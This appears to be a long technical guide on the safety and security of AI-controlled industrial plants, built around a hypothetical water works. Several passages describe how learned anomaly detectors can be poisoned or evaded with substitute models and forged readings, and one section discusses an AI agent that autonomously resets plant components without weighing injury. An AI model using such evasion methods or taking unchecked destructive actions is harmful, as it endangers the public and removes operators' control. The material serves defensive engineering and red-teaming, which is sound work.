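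The experiment probably exaggerates this weakness for new attacks. For most detectors, the researchers randomly split the same recordings into training and test samples. At the 1% level, they added about 2,800 attack samples to the training data, or one for every 20 seconds of recorded attack, so most test samples closely resembled a sample in the contaminated training data. This is similar to a situation where an intruder rehearses an attack and later repeats it. Detectors might still catch a different type of attack.

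In other respects, the experiment made detection easier than it might be in a real plant. Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold on clean, labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have. They also did not design the contamination to do as much damage as possible. They cite experiments from 2009 in which Rubinstein and colleagues used deliberate poisoning to distort PCA detectors specifically. PCA's small loss at SWaT is therefore good evidence that it can withstand stray attack data and crude tampering, but not that it can withstand an attacker who has studied PCA. Earlier work by Kravchik and colleagues on industrial detectors mostly concerned neural networks that keep learning while in use.

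Staff can check training data against chemical deliveries as well as laboratory samples and maintenance records. If the water works' records show that the pump used 600 kilograms of a chemical in a month, but deliveries and remaining stock account for only 510, the true dose may have been 15% lower than recorded.

They can also train a separate detector on each month of data and have it score the other months. If many of the detectors flag the same month, that month needs an explanation, although it may just have had unusual weather. Finally, if a new version of the detector misses a recorded staged attack that the previous version caught, it may have learned to treat similar activity as normal. None of these checks would reliably find a subtle attack that began before the oldest records.

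### How much the defences help

Keeping information secret makes attacks less precise. Bi and Zhang (2014) propose hiding the exact electrical properties of some power lines so that an attacker cannot calculate *H* correctly. In the three-meter example, suppose meter 3 reads 1.2 times the difference, but the attacker believes the factor is 1. Their attack leaves a mismatch of 0.2 between the readings, compared with 1.2 if they had changed only meter 1. The detector catches the attack only if its threshold is low enough to flag a mismatch of 0.2.

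Learned detectors are harder to keep secret, because an attacker can train a substitute. Chebolu and colleagues prepared attacks on substitutes of the same type as the real models, some trained on as little as a tenth of the data. The median harm from these attacks was between 0.058 and 0.156, compared with 0.155 for attacks prepared on the real models. The real detector also showed almost no sign of the attacks prepared on substitutes.

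*Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita, 2022) proposes choosing at random which sensors the estimator uses. In the example, an attacker who expects it to use meters 1 and 2 might falsify only meter 1. When the estimator switches to meters 2 and 3, its estimate of *x*₁ jumps from 6 back to 5, which reveals the attack. If the attacker has falsified meters 1 and 3 consistently, both pairs give 6. Varying the sensors therefore helps against attackers with limited access, but not against those who can falsify every meter that *a* = *Hc* requires.

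Deliberate test signals, such as the unannounced dose changes suggested earlier, can expose replayed sensor readings. Erba and colleagues leave them out of their experiments by assuming that the control room does not probe the plant for manipulation. Suppose the controller at the water works randomly raises or lowers the dose by 2%, which changes a concentration of 2 milligrams per litre by 0.04, and that sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying each reading's deviation by the sign of the dose change and averaging over *N* samples gives about 0.04 if the readings are live and about zero if they are replayed, with an uncertainty of 0.1/√*N*.

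Separating the two by four standard deviations takes 100 samples, or more than eight hours at one sample every five minutes. Doubling the test signal cuts this to about two hours but disturbs the dose twice as much. An attacker who can read the signal and predict the plant's response can forge that response, so the signal has to be unpredictable and the detector has to receive it by a protected route.

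If a system combines physical and learned detectors, an attacker has to evade both. The digital twin in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* partly combines the two. It fits a model of the plant to recorded data, then checks whether the residuals of different sensors still vary together as usual. This could catch a set of false readings that each stay within their normal range. But the paper tests the twin only on recorded attacks, and an attacker who knows its threshold could try to stay below that too.

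Two detectors also produce more false alarms than one. If the plant loosens both thresholds to compensate, the attacker regains some ability to evade detection. An additional independent reading usually helps more than an additional algorithm. In a second test, on crop-yield data from five sources, Chebolu and colleagues found six harmful blind spots among the 31 possible groups of sources. Checking one source directly reduced the blind spots to two, and checking a second source as well eliminated them.

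### A procedure for safe red-teaming

Red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses, should not involve sending false readings to a controller that is treating drinking water. Urbina and colleagues suggest using data from the real plant to count false alarms, and simulation to test attacks that could break equipment, such as switching a pump on and off rapidly. A test facility falls between the two. The procedure below applies this approach to the water works.

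1. Define the harm and the limits of the test. For example, the attackers win if the average concentration over a day falls below 1.6 milligrams per litre (an assumed limit) without an alarm. Agree in writing which systems they may touch and who can stop the test.
2. Freeze the detector and give the red team a copy on an isolated computer, with its threshold and some of its training data.
3. Start with forgeries that need no knowledge of the detector: constant values, replays and slow drifts. Then let the team optimise against the copy. Umer and colleagues describe a way to generate new attack patterns automatically, which reduces the dependence on what the team happens to think of.
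4. Vary the access, from one sensor to one PLC to the whole plant network. With many sensors there are too many groups to try, so rank them by margin or by their influence on the dose.
5. Run the successful forgeries in a simulator that includes the controller. A falsified recording shows only whether the detector raises an alarm, whereas the simulator also shows what the controller does with the false reading and how far the concentration moves.
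6. Repeat the worst cases in a test facility whose water reaches no customers. Keep its trips and mechanical limits active, and have someone at the emergency stop.
7. In the live plant, feed falsified data only to a second copy of the detector, over a one-way link, with its alarms going to the test team. Tell the shift supervisor, and stop at once if the real detector raises an alarm, because a real attack could coincide with the test.
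8. For each level of access, record the greatest undetected harm alongside the number of false alarms per week. Then take away the team's knowledge of the threshold and the model, and record how much the harm shrinks.

If falsifying a single flow meter lets the team hold the concentration at 1.4 for a day, the works has to protect that meter, add an independent reading or narrow the range of doses the model may set. It can also lower the threshold, but only if staff can handle the extra alarms. The team should then attack the changed system again, since there may be another route that it had no reason to try while the first one worked. The team's recordings and notes could serve as instructions for attacking the plant, so they should be stored on a device with no network connection.

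## Responding to an alarm without creating a new hazard

Staff can cause harm by responding to an alarm too late or by responding to a false one. If the operators at the water works stop treatment because of a forged reading, the tank starts to empty and the attacker has interrupted the supply without tampering with the pump. How long staff have to check an alarm depends on how fast the process is moving, so the plan for each alarm should start with a calculation of that time.

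### The time budget

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* follows IEC 61508 in defining process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would occur if the safety function did not act. In an attack, the period starts with the attacker's command.

Suppose a false command opens the inlet valve of a tank. The water is 2 metres deep and rises 5 millimetres a second, so it reaches the rim, at 4 metres, after 400 seconds. The detector takes 120 seconds to raise an alarm, and an operator takes 600 seconds to respond. A separate level switch at 3.5 metres closes a second valve in 35 seconds, including the switch's delay. All these numbers are assumed.

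| Response | Time after the false command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, then operator | 120 + 600 = 720 s | 320 s too late |
| Detector with no delay, then operator | 600 s | 200 s too late |
| Level switch and second valve | 300 + 35 = 335 s | 65 s to spare |

Even a perfect detector could not prevent the overflow if an operator had to act on its alarm, so the protection has to be a conventional interlock. In this case, the interlock is the level switch with its own valve.

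Engineers also use "process safety time" for a shorter period. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, count from the moment the process reaches the alarm setting:

process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − alarm setting) / rate of change

For the level switch, this gives (4 − 3.5)/0.005, or 100 seconds. A designer who used 400 seconds by mistake might buy a valve that closes far too slowly. A member of the committee for the process industry's safety standard said on a Kenexis podcast (2025) that people often use the term wrongly, and that the committee was adding a new term, "maximum equipment response time". Equipment also slows with age, so Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, advises designers to make sure that the response is still fast enough at the end of the equipment's service. If the valve's closing time grew from 30 to 60 seconds,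 the interlock would need 65 of its 100 seconds.

The operator's 600 seconds are optimistic. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guide that counts an alarm as a layer of protection only if operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. They simulated three failures in a distillation unit: high temperature at the gas compressor outlet, high pressure in the column, and a low liquid level in the column. In all three, the time available was well below that minimum, so none of the alarms could count as a layer of protection.

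An alarm may therefore rely on a person only if

detection time + operator's response time + equipment's response time < process safety time

With 20 minutes for the operator and 30 seconds for the valve, the tank would need 1,350 seconds. A narrower inlet pipe that cut the flow to 29% would provide that time. An alarm for a low dose easily passes the test. If detection takes 25 minutes and staff need another 30, they will still act long before the concentration in the full tank falls by half, which takes about four hours.

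The amount by which an alarm can reduce risk is also limited. According to HSE's *Control systems*, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* accordingly treats an alarm that has to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten as a safety instrumented system, with the operator as part of it. The one-in-ten figure applies to operators who receive true information, and operators may fail nearly every time if an intruder controls their screens.

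Nobody can calculate how much time there is to respond to an intrusion alarm, because the attacker decides when to act. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant waited 11 days, but Booz Allen's fastest reported run reached the control zone in less than the 20 minutes allowed for a single operator response. Intrusion alarms can go to people as long as the plant stays safe if nobody responds in time.

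### From the alarm to the restart

The sequence below is for alarms that leave time for a person to respond. When there isn't time, the interlock brings the equipment to its safe state and staff investigate afterwards.

1. Confirm the alarm with a measurement that does not use the plant network, such as a water sample or the weight of the chemical container. Set a deadline based on the time budget. If there is no answer by then, treat the alarm as genuine.
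2. Find out whether the safety function can still be trusted. For a programmable system, staff check that its key switch blocks reprogramming and compare its program with a copy stored offline. For the trip at the water works, a technician can feed in a test signal and see whether it cuts the power.
3. Choose between continuing, isolating, manual control and shutdown.
4. Save the evidence, including the PLC's program, memory and logs, before anyone resets it, because a reset can delete the logs, as it did in Poland. If people are in danger, the reset comes first.
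5. Restore the plant from versions that staff know to be good, beginning with the protection and ending with the AI.

The second step matters even when the measurement looks normal. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a level sensor on a petrol tank failed, so the operators got no high-level alarm. The independent switch that should have stopped the flow failed too. EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report* puts the overfill at about forty minutes, which might have been long enough for someone to stop it if they had known. No attacker was involved, but someone who can falsify a reading and disable a shutoff switch could cause the same two failures.

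| Choice | When it is suitable | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and watch | An independent reading is normal and the protection works | The intruder gets more time |
| Isolate the affected part | There are signs of intrusion but the process is healthy | Staff lose remote monitoring and the supplier's help |
| Manual control | Controllers or readings are unreliable and the process is slow | Mistakes and exhaustion |
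| Shutdown | The protection is unreliable, or the process is moving too fast for people | Loss of supply, and the risks of restarting |

Isolating can also mean taking the AI out of the control loop. CISA and its partners advise that operators' incident plans include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. If staff at the water works confirm from the container's weight that the dose is low, they can switch the pump to the proportional backup and keep treating water while they examine the model.

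The pressure to restart is strongest when a shutdown looks like an equipment fault. The Saudi plant attacked with Triton resumed production after its June shutdown while the intruders were still in its network. Staff should not restart after an unexplained trip until they have compared the safety system's program with the stored copy. They should also replace passwords before reconnecting anything, or the intruder can return. Complete recovery can be slow. Hoffman's *Don't Just Detect, Restore* reports from a 2025 survey that almost 20% of industrial incidents took more than a month to remediate.

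### False alarms, forged alarms and alarm fatigue

Stopping the plant at every alarm can cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector raises one false alarm a week, each stop and restart has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, and without the detector an attack would injure someone once in 100 years. Stopping every time would cause 52 × 0.001 = 0.052 injuries a year, or about one every 19 years, which is about five times the rate from attacks without the detector.

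If every alarm stops the pump, an attacker can interrupt treatment by forging one abnormal reading, which takes less access and knowledge than overdosing the water. The attacker can also repeat the forgery until staff ignore the detector or switch it off. Confirming alarms by hand defeats most of these forgeries because the attacker would have to be on site to falsify the check, but each check takes staff time.

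Operators already receive many alarms from ordinary equipment. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry benchmark of no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, or 72 in a 12-hour shift, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At one Esso site, investigators counted 8,500 in a single shift, about one every five seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms that quickly, so operators in that position acknowledge them without reading them. An intruder who pushes dozens of readings out of range at once could hide the one alarm that matters. The detector should combine alarms with a common cause into one, and the alarm for a dangerous concentration should have its own light and sound, wired separately.

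### How long people can run a plant by hand

Operators usually fall back on manual control when they do not trust the computers. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by SANS, a US training organisation. Only 15% rated their sites fully capable of running critical processes safely by hand for over 48 hours if central control was lost. Another 34% rated theirs partially capable, and 40% could not say.

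These survey answers are opinions, not test results, and Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The many respondents who did not know may be the most telling group, since staff at a plant that had practised manual operation for two days would know. In a 2023 SANS survey, 56% of respondents had an exercised plan for reduced or manual operation, but they were answering a different question, so the two figures do not show a decline.

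Security executives were more optimistic in a separate survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker took over the company's office systems, though 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The question was also different, and SANS did not publish the number of executives. But the executives also reported that plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to work those controls, have to attend only 58% of their attack exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security.

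Forty-eight hours may not be enough. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents put the facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. Staff can run out sooner. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk. If only two technicians at the water works can dose by hand, they must alternate 12-hour shifts, and manual operation ends if either falls ill. AI makes this worse if staff stop practising manual dosing because the model normally sets the dose. At least once a year, the works should hold a drill that lasts several shifts, with the model switched off and the trip still active.

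### An agent that resets the plant

Software can respond in seconds and does not get tired. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an AI agent that decides by itself when to reset parts of an industrial network. Their test system was a software replica with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. In the test scenario, an attacker who already has access to the office network scans for computers, breaks into one, learns how it controls the PLCs and then tampers with a tank.

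The agent observes this only indirectly, through six counts of data packets that it receives every 30 seconds. The counts cover traffic between the network's zones and to or from individual machines. The agent can reset one supervisory computer, one tank process, or everything, or it can take no action. A reset reboots the component and changes its login details and network address, which removes the intruder but can interrupt the process.

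To learn what attacks look like in these counts, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or 14 days of traffic. Covering every combination of system state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or 95 years. They therefore assumed that the traffic depends only on the attacker's current action. The agent then practised in a faster simulation, where it learned to keep the total of these costs low:

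| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer scanned by the attacker | 0.2 per period |
| Computer broken into | 1.5 per period |
| Computer used to study the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per period |
| Reset of one computer | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |

The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attack has progressed and updates them after each period. In the replica, it faced three types of attacker, in 20 runs of 50 minutes each. Its losses were lower than those of two versions that worked directly from the packet counts, and close to those of an agent that could observe everything. The fastest attack in the model takes five periods, or two and a half minutes, which is too fast for any human team to keep up.

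The agent did not learn when a reset is dangerous, because resetting a tank process costs 3 whether the tank is idle or about to overflow, and no cost represents an injury. For comparison, Le and Stadler tested a simple rule that acts when the expected cost of an intrusion exceeds a threshold based on the cost of a reset. If the threshold is 3, the rule resets a tank process once the probability of tampering passes 30%, so up to 70% of such resets could interrupt a healthy process. The published results give only total costs, so they do not show how often the learned agent reset healthy processes.

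Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety or tested other networks or types of attack. Pogorelec (2026) also points out, in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real defender would not have. All three test attackers also had the same goal, which was to reach the tanks. An attacker who instead wanted resets could try to imitate the traffic of an intrusion so that the agent causes an outage. Pogorelec suggests showing operators the estimated probability that each computer is compromised, which would be useful without giving the software any control.

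*Reinforcement learning in action* (2026) reports that two other learned agents also chose effective, well-timed defences, again in an emulated environment. Neither study is evidence that such an agent would be safe in a working plant.

### When automatic action is defensible

The case for autonomous defence rests on speed. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that attackers with AI can target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up, and asks the US government to support AI-enabled defences. Many small plants have no security staff at night, which gives them another reason to want such defences.

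Opponents point out that rebooting a controller by mistake can leave a valve open or a machine moving while a technician is beside it, whereas rebooting an office computer by mistake loses someone a few minutes' work. Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) want plant engineers to have a larger say in how AI is used, because interrupting a physical process has consequences. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

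The argument from speed is convincing for the network but much weaker for the process. An interlock already responds to a rising tank faster than an operator or a learned agent that decides every 30 seconds, and it does not have to work out whether the cause is an attack. AI is more useful for cutting off an intruder before they reach the controllers. Limited automatic action seems defensible if it meets all of these conditions:

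- The plant stays safe if the action happens at the worst possible moment, or fails to happen at all.
- A person could not respond in time.
- The action cannot weaken a safety function or lock out the operators, and staff on site can reverse it.
- It can happen only a fixed number of times before a person has to approve the next one, so that an attacker cannot trigger it endlessly.
- The system saves the logs first and tells operators what it has done.
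- Testers have tried to provoke the action with forged alarms.

| Automatic action at the water works | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End a contractor's remote session | Yes | Treatment does not depend on it |
| Disconnect the plant from the office network | Yes, after a drill | The drill shows whether anything in the plant needs the connection |
| Replace the model with the proportional backup | Yes, with a key to switch back | The backup's doses are safe for all water the works normally receives |
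| Reboot the pump's PLC | No | Treatment may stop, and the logs may be lost |
| Change or bypass the trip | Never | It could remove the last protection against an overdose |

The works could reconsider the ban on rebooting the PLC if the backup took over the pump first and a separate device stored the logs. Engineers would have to test that handover with the pump at full speed, at low flow and during maintenance, since an attacker could trigger the reboot at any of those times.

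## Showing that the system meets standards and law

The water works now has layers of protection, a tested detector and a response plan, but its owner still has to convince an inspector, an insurer or the local council that customers are acceptably safe. Standards support parts of this argument, and the law requires some of it. No published standard for industrial plants yet sets requirements for a learned model that someone may try to deceive, so the owner has to make that part of the argument without one.

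### Which document answers which question

| Document | Question it helps to answer | Edition or stage | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | How reliable must a safety function be, and how should engineers develop it? | 2010; third edition at the final vote | Learned models at SIL 2 or above |
| IEC 61511 | The same, for safety instrumented systems in process plants | Whole series reissued in June 2026 | Learned models |
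| IEC 62443 | Which attackers should a control system withstand, and how? | Separate parts, such as 3-3 (2013) and 2-1 (2024) | Whether a breach injures anyone; deceptive inputs |
| IEC TR 63069 | How do safety and security work fit together? | Technical report, 2019 | AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Where can AI stand in relation to a safety function, and what can limit it? | Technical report, January 2024 | It contains guidance but no requirements |
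| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | What must developers do when they use AI in safety functions? | In preparation | Nobody can comply with it yet |

IEC 62443 defines four security levels according to the threat a system must withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 covers attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. Engineers divide the plant into zones and control the links between them, so the trip at the water works would be a zone with no link to the plant network. Security levels can't be converted into SILs, because a SIL is a range of failure probabilities and a security level describes a type of threat.

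The safety standard IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis if an attack is reasonably foreseeable, and IEC 61511, also a safety standard, requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. IEC refers readers of the new edition of 61508 to TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security work.

Road vehicles have their own standards. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800, an interim standard (ISO, 2024), covers AI and includes a chapter on applying ISO 26262 to it.

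None of these documents fully covers an attack in which someone puts a sticker on a stop sign to make a car's neural network misread it. Nothing in the car has failed, so standards for malfunctions do not apply, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse. A threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 can identify the attack but provides no way to show that the network resists it. PAS 8800 comes closest, because it requires developers to argue that the system is robust.

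### Two documents in preparation

IEC registered the final text of the new software part of 61508 on 1 June 2026. For several other parts, IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the close of the final vote. Until the third edition is out, owners should cite the IEC (2010) edition. Several of the changes matter for learned components:

- Part 1 separates more clearly the SIL that a function needs from the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved through their methods. It also adds requirements on how independent the assessors must be.
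- Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions and on failures with a common cause, according to IEC.
- Part 3 adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. IEC also gives "data driven systems" an annex of their own. In the 2010 edition, this term referred to software configured through tables and parameters, so the title is no proof that the annex covers trained models.

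TS 22440 started as a single document, but ISO/IEC replaced that project with a multi-part one on 6 May 2024. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance, including "general considerations" on how security threats affect safety (ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*). Part 3, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. A technical specification normally needs another ballot after that.

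### Whether the existing approach can stretch that far

TS 22440 assumes that functional safety standards can be extended to cover AI, as they were once extended to cover software. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. For models that cannot follow the existing rules directly, TR 5469 divides the creation and use of a model into three stages and derives acceptance criteria for each. According to the introduction of ISO/IEC (2024), developers can show that a model is compatible with safety requirements if science already explains how its inputs determine the right output.

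Sceptics can cite the same report, which lists obstacles to verification including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. Safety engineers conventionally trace each test back to a requirement, but they can't fully do this for pedestrian detection because nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian.

Each position seems right about a different kind of model. The dosing model has ten inputs, chemists know roughly what dose each kind of water needs, and engineers can calculate limits on the output of a small network. Extending the standards to such a model looks feasible, at least at the lower SILs. A camera model has none of these advantages, and even the most robust photograph classifier described earlier fails on 38% of attacked images. For cameras, engineers can currently apply the standards to the monitor, the backup and the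 limits around the model, but not convincingly to the model itself.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Governments have tried to help in the meantime. On 3 December 2025, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published the guidance cited throughout the earlier sections. The other authors are the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They set out four principles for owners of critical infrastructure:

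1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the skills that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI is justified in this part of the plant, and what it does to data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, audits and tests outside production first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations.

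The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The agencies concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They point owners to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on securing AI models and their data.

The guidance is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to measure success. Its worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms need only be "rare". Although contributors included Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell AI-based detection, the agencies tell owners to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs.

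### What EU law requires, and from when

EU law is binding but less specific. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Work on the European AI standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

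| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, including Article 15, for safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
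| 2 August 2028 | AI Act for AI in other regulated products; matching AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In the regulation, the last date appears in a paragraph on systems already on the market, so a city that buys a new high-risk model for its waterworks in 2028 should not expect to have until 2030 to comply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, presents the date more broadly, as the deadline for all high-risk systems that public authorities use.

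Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but gives no figures for it. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical measures must, "where appropriate", address poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The permitted ways to achieve robustness include backup and fail-safe plans, which suit a design like that of the water works. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

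It is debatable whether the dosing model is high-risk. The amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, even if its purpose is only to optimise performance. Underdosed water could make people ill, so the model seems to qualify. The owner could reply that an independent monitor would prevent the harm. A draft example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page supports that reply. It exempts a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work independently. But that tool only analyses data, while the dosing model controls the process. The owner should plan to meet Article 15.

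The detector is harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that AI used solely for cybersecurity is outside the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft examples exempt a system that looks for intruders in grid networks. They treat a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions as high-risk, but exempt one whose anomalies a human operator checks. The exemption probably applies if the works uses its detector only to warn of intruders. If the owner also counts the detector as protection against overdosing, it is hard to argue that its purpose is solely cybersecurity.

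The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial hardware and software that connects to a device or network. A high-risk AI product that meets the conditions in that Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but the supplier must still show accuracy and robustness. A works that trains a model for its own use cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products on the market, but the AI Act also applies to systems that an organisation builds for itself. The NIS2 Directive requires larger water suppliers to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents.

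For machinery, such as a robot whose vision system detects people, most AI Act duties no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect depends on what those requirements contain. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act until machinery standards for AI exist. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, which include protection against foreseeable malicious interference with control systems, apply from January 2027 in any case.

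### US rules that bind

In the United States, most binding requirements come from sector rules that were not written with machine learning in mind. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computer systems and review the assessment every five years, but it does not specify a level of technical protection. Grid operators can be fined for violating mandatory cybersecurity standards. One of these standards, CIP-015, will require the more important sites to monitor their internal networks for anomalies, with the first deadlines in 2028, but it does not require them to use AI.

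Chemical plants that hold large quantities of listed substances must follow the workplace regulator's process safety rule. The rule requires recognised good engineering practice and a written procedure for managing changes. The regulator has accepted the American counterpart of IEC 61511 as an example of good practice. Car makers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator can order a recall afterwards.

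### An assurance case for the water works

None of these rules specifies how the owner should combine the evidence. An assurance case combines it into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The top claim for the water works could be that no customer receives water outside the safe limits for long enough to suffer harm, even during an attack by any of the four attackers the designers planned for. The claim assumes a full tank, a locked site, and the kinds of water the works normally receives. All figures in the table are assumed, and come from earlier sections.

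| Claim | Evidence | Attack that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The dosing model cannot move the dose more than 20% from a fixed table | A test of the PLC's limits with extreme requests; a health assessment of weeks at the edge of the range | A saboteur reprograms the PLC |
| The trip stops an overdose and fails on at most 1 in 200 demands | Failure records, yearly tests, measured response time, an inspection of every cable | Someone on site falsifies the trip's sensor, and an accomplice speeds up the pump |
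| The low-concentration monitor alerts staff within 30 minutes and starts the backup | Tests with diluted samples; a drill with the plant network switched off | Someone on site tampers with the monitor's sensor |
| The detector catches over 90% of attacks like those in its acceptance test | 29 staged attacks without a miss; a 12-week silent trial | An intruder replays old readings or has poisoned the training data |

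A reviewer can check the argument by removing one claim at a time and seeing whether the top claim still holds. It holds without the claim about the detector, as it should, because the detector has the weakest evidence. If the claim about the dosing model is wrong, the trip and the monitor still protect customers. If the claim about the trip is wrong, customers have too little protection against an overdose, unless the monitor's sensor can also stop the pump, as suggested earlier.

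With that change, the argument depends on keeping attackers away from both instruments, so it also needs evidence that the locked site is secure, such as alarms on the cabinets and a record of who holds the keys. People who write an assurance case tend to collect evidence that supports it, so someone outside the project should fill in the right-hand column.

### What credit a detector can earn

Owners will be tempted to rely on the detector so that the trip can be less reliable. Suppose the tolerable rate of overdoses is one in 1,000 years. Without the trip, faults would cause one every two years, so the protection must fail on no more than 0.2% of demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. The trip fails on 0.5%, which gives one overdose in 400 years. The works therefore needs to reduce the risk by a further factor of 2.5, which it can do in three ways.

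The detector could count as a separate layer of protection. It and the operator together would have to prevent 60% of the overdoses that get past the trip. If operators fail to act one time in ten, the detector has to catch 67% of those overdoses (0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.6). That may be achievable if the detector does not share the trip's sensor and the alarm leaves the operator at least 20 minutes to respond. Under IEC 61511, a layer in the ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold risk reduction. To reach that, the detector would have to catch every overdose, because the operator's failures already use up the permitted 10%.

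Alternatively, the detector could look for hidden failures in the trip itself. If it revealed 60% of them within a day, the trip would be out of order for about 0.002 of the time (0.4 × 0.005), which is just enough. Evidence for this is easier to collect, because sensors drift in the same ways at many plants and nobody is trying to hide the drift. But plant data cannot reveal a worn relay that will fail to open, so 60% may not be achievable. The detector would also become part of the safety-related system (usage level A2 in TR 5469) and would have to meet its requirements.

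The works could also leave the AI out and test the trip every three months instead of every year. The trip would then fail on 0.00125 of demands, which gives one overdose in 1,600 years. This is better than either use of the detector and needs no new kind of evidence.

These figures apply only to faults. The detector may catch almost no attacks by someone who can replay readings, so it should get no numerical credit for them.

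More testing would do little to change this. The 29 staged attacks support a failure rate below 10%, which only reaches the threshold of SIL 1. Reaching SIL 2 in the same way would take 299 attacks without a miss, and they would still not be a random sample of future attacks. A SIL also depends on systematic capability, which assessors judge by how the developers specified the function, chose their tools and controlled changes. Years of trouble-free operation cannot replace this evidence if nobody attacked the plant during that time, and the operating record has to start again after each retraining.

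### What reopens the case

The evidence applies to particular versions, connections and operating conditions. The works should decide in advance which changes reopen which claims.

| Event | What to review | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the dosing model | The claim about the model | Repeat the stored tests and the search for harmful inputs; compare doses with the first approved version |
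| A retrained detector | The claim about the detector | Replay the staged attacks and the silent trial |
| A newly announced weakness in the PLC or a library | Every claim that assumed an attacker could not get in that way | Install a tested update or close the route within seven days |
| Attack tools that need less skill | The four attacker profiles | Repeat the strongest attacks with current tools, at least once a year |
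| A new pump, chemical or water source | Everything, starting with the hazard analysis | Recalculate limits and response times; collect new training data |
| A new connection, for example for remote support | The independence of the trip and the monitor | Trace the connection before anyone plugs it in |

A small update can justify a short review only if the engineers can show what it leaves unchanged. They can do this for a new alarm message by comparing the code. After a model is retrained, they have to repeat all the tests, even if the supplier calls the change minor.

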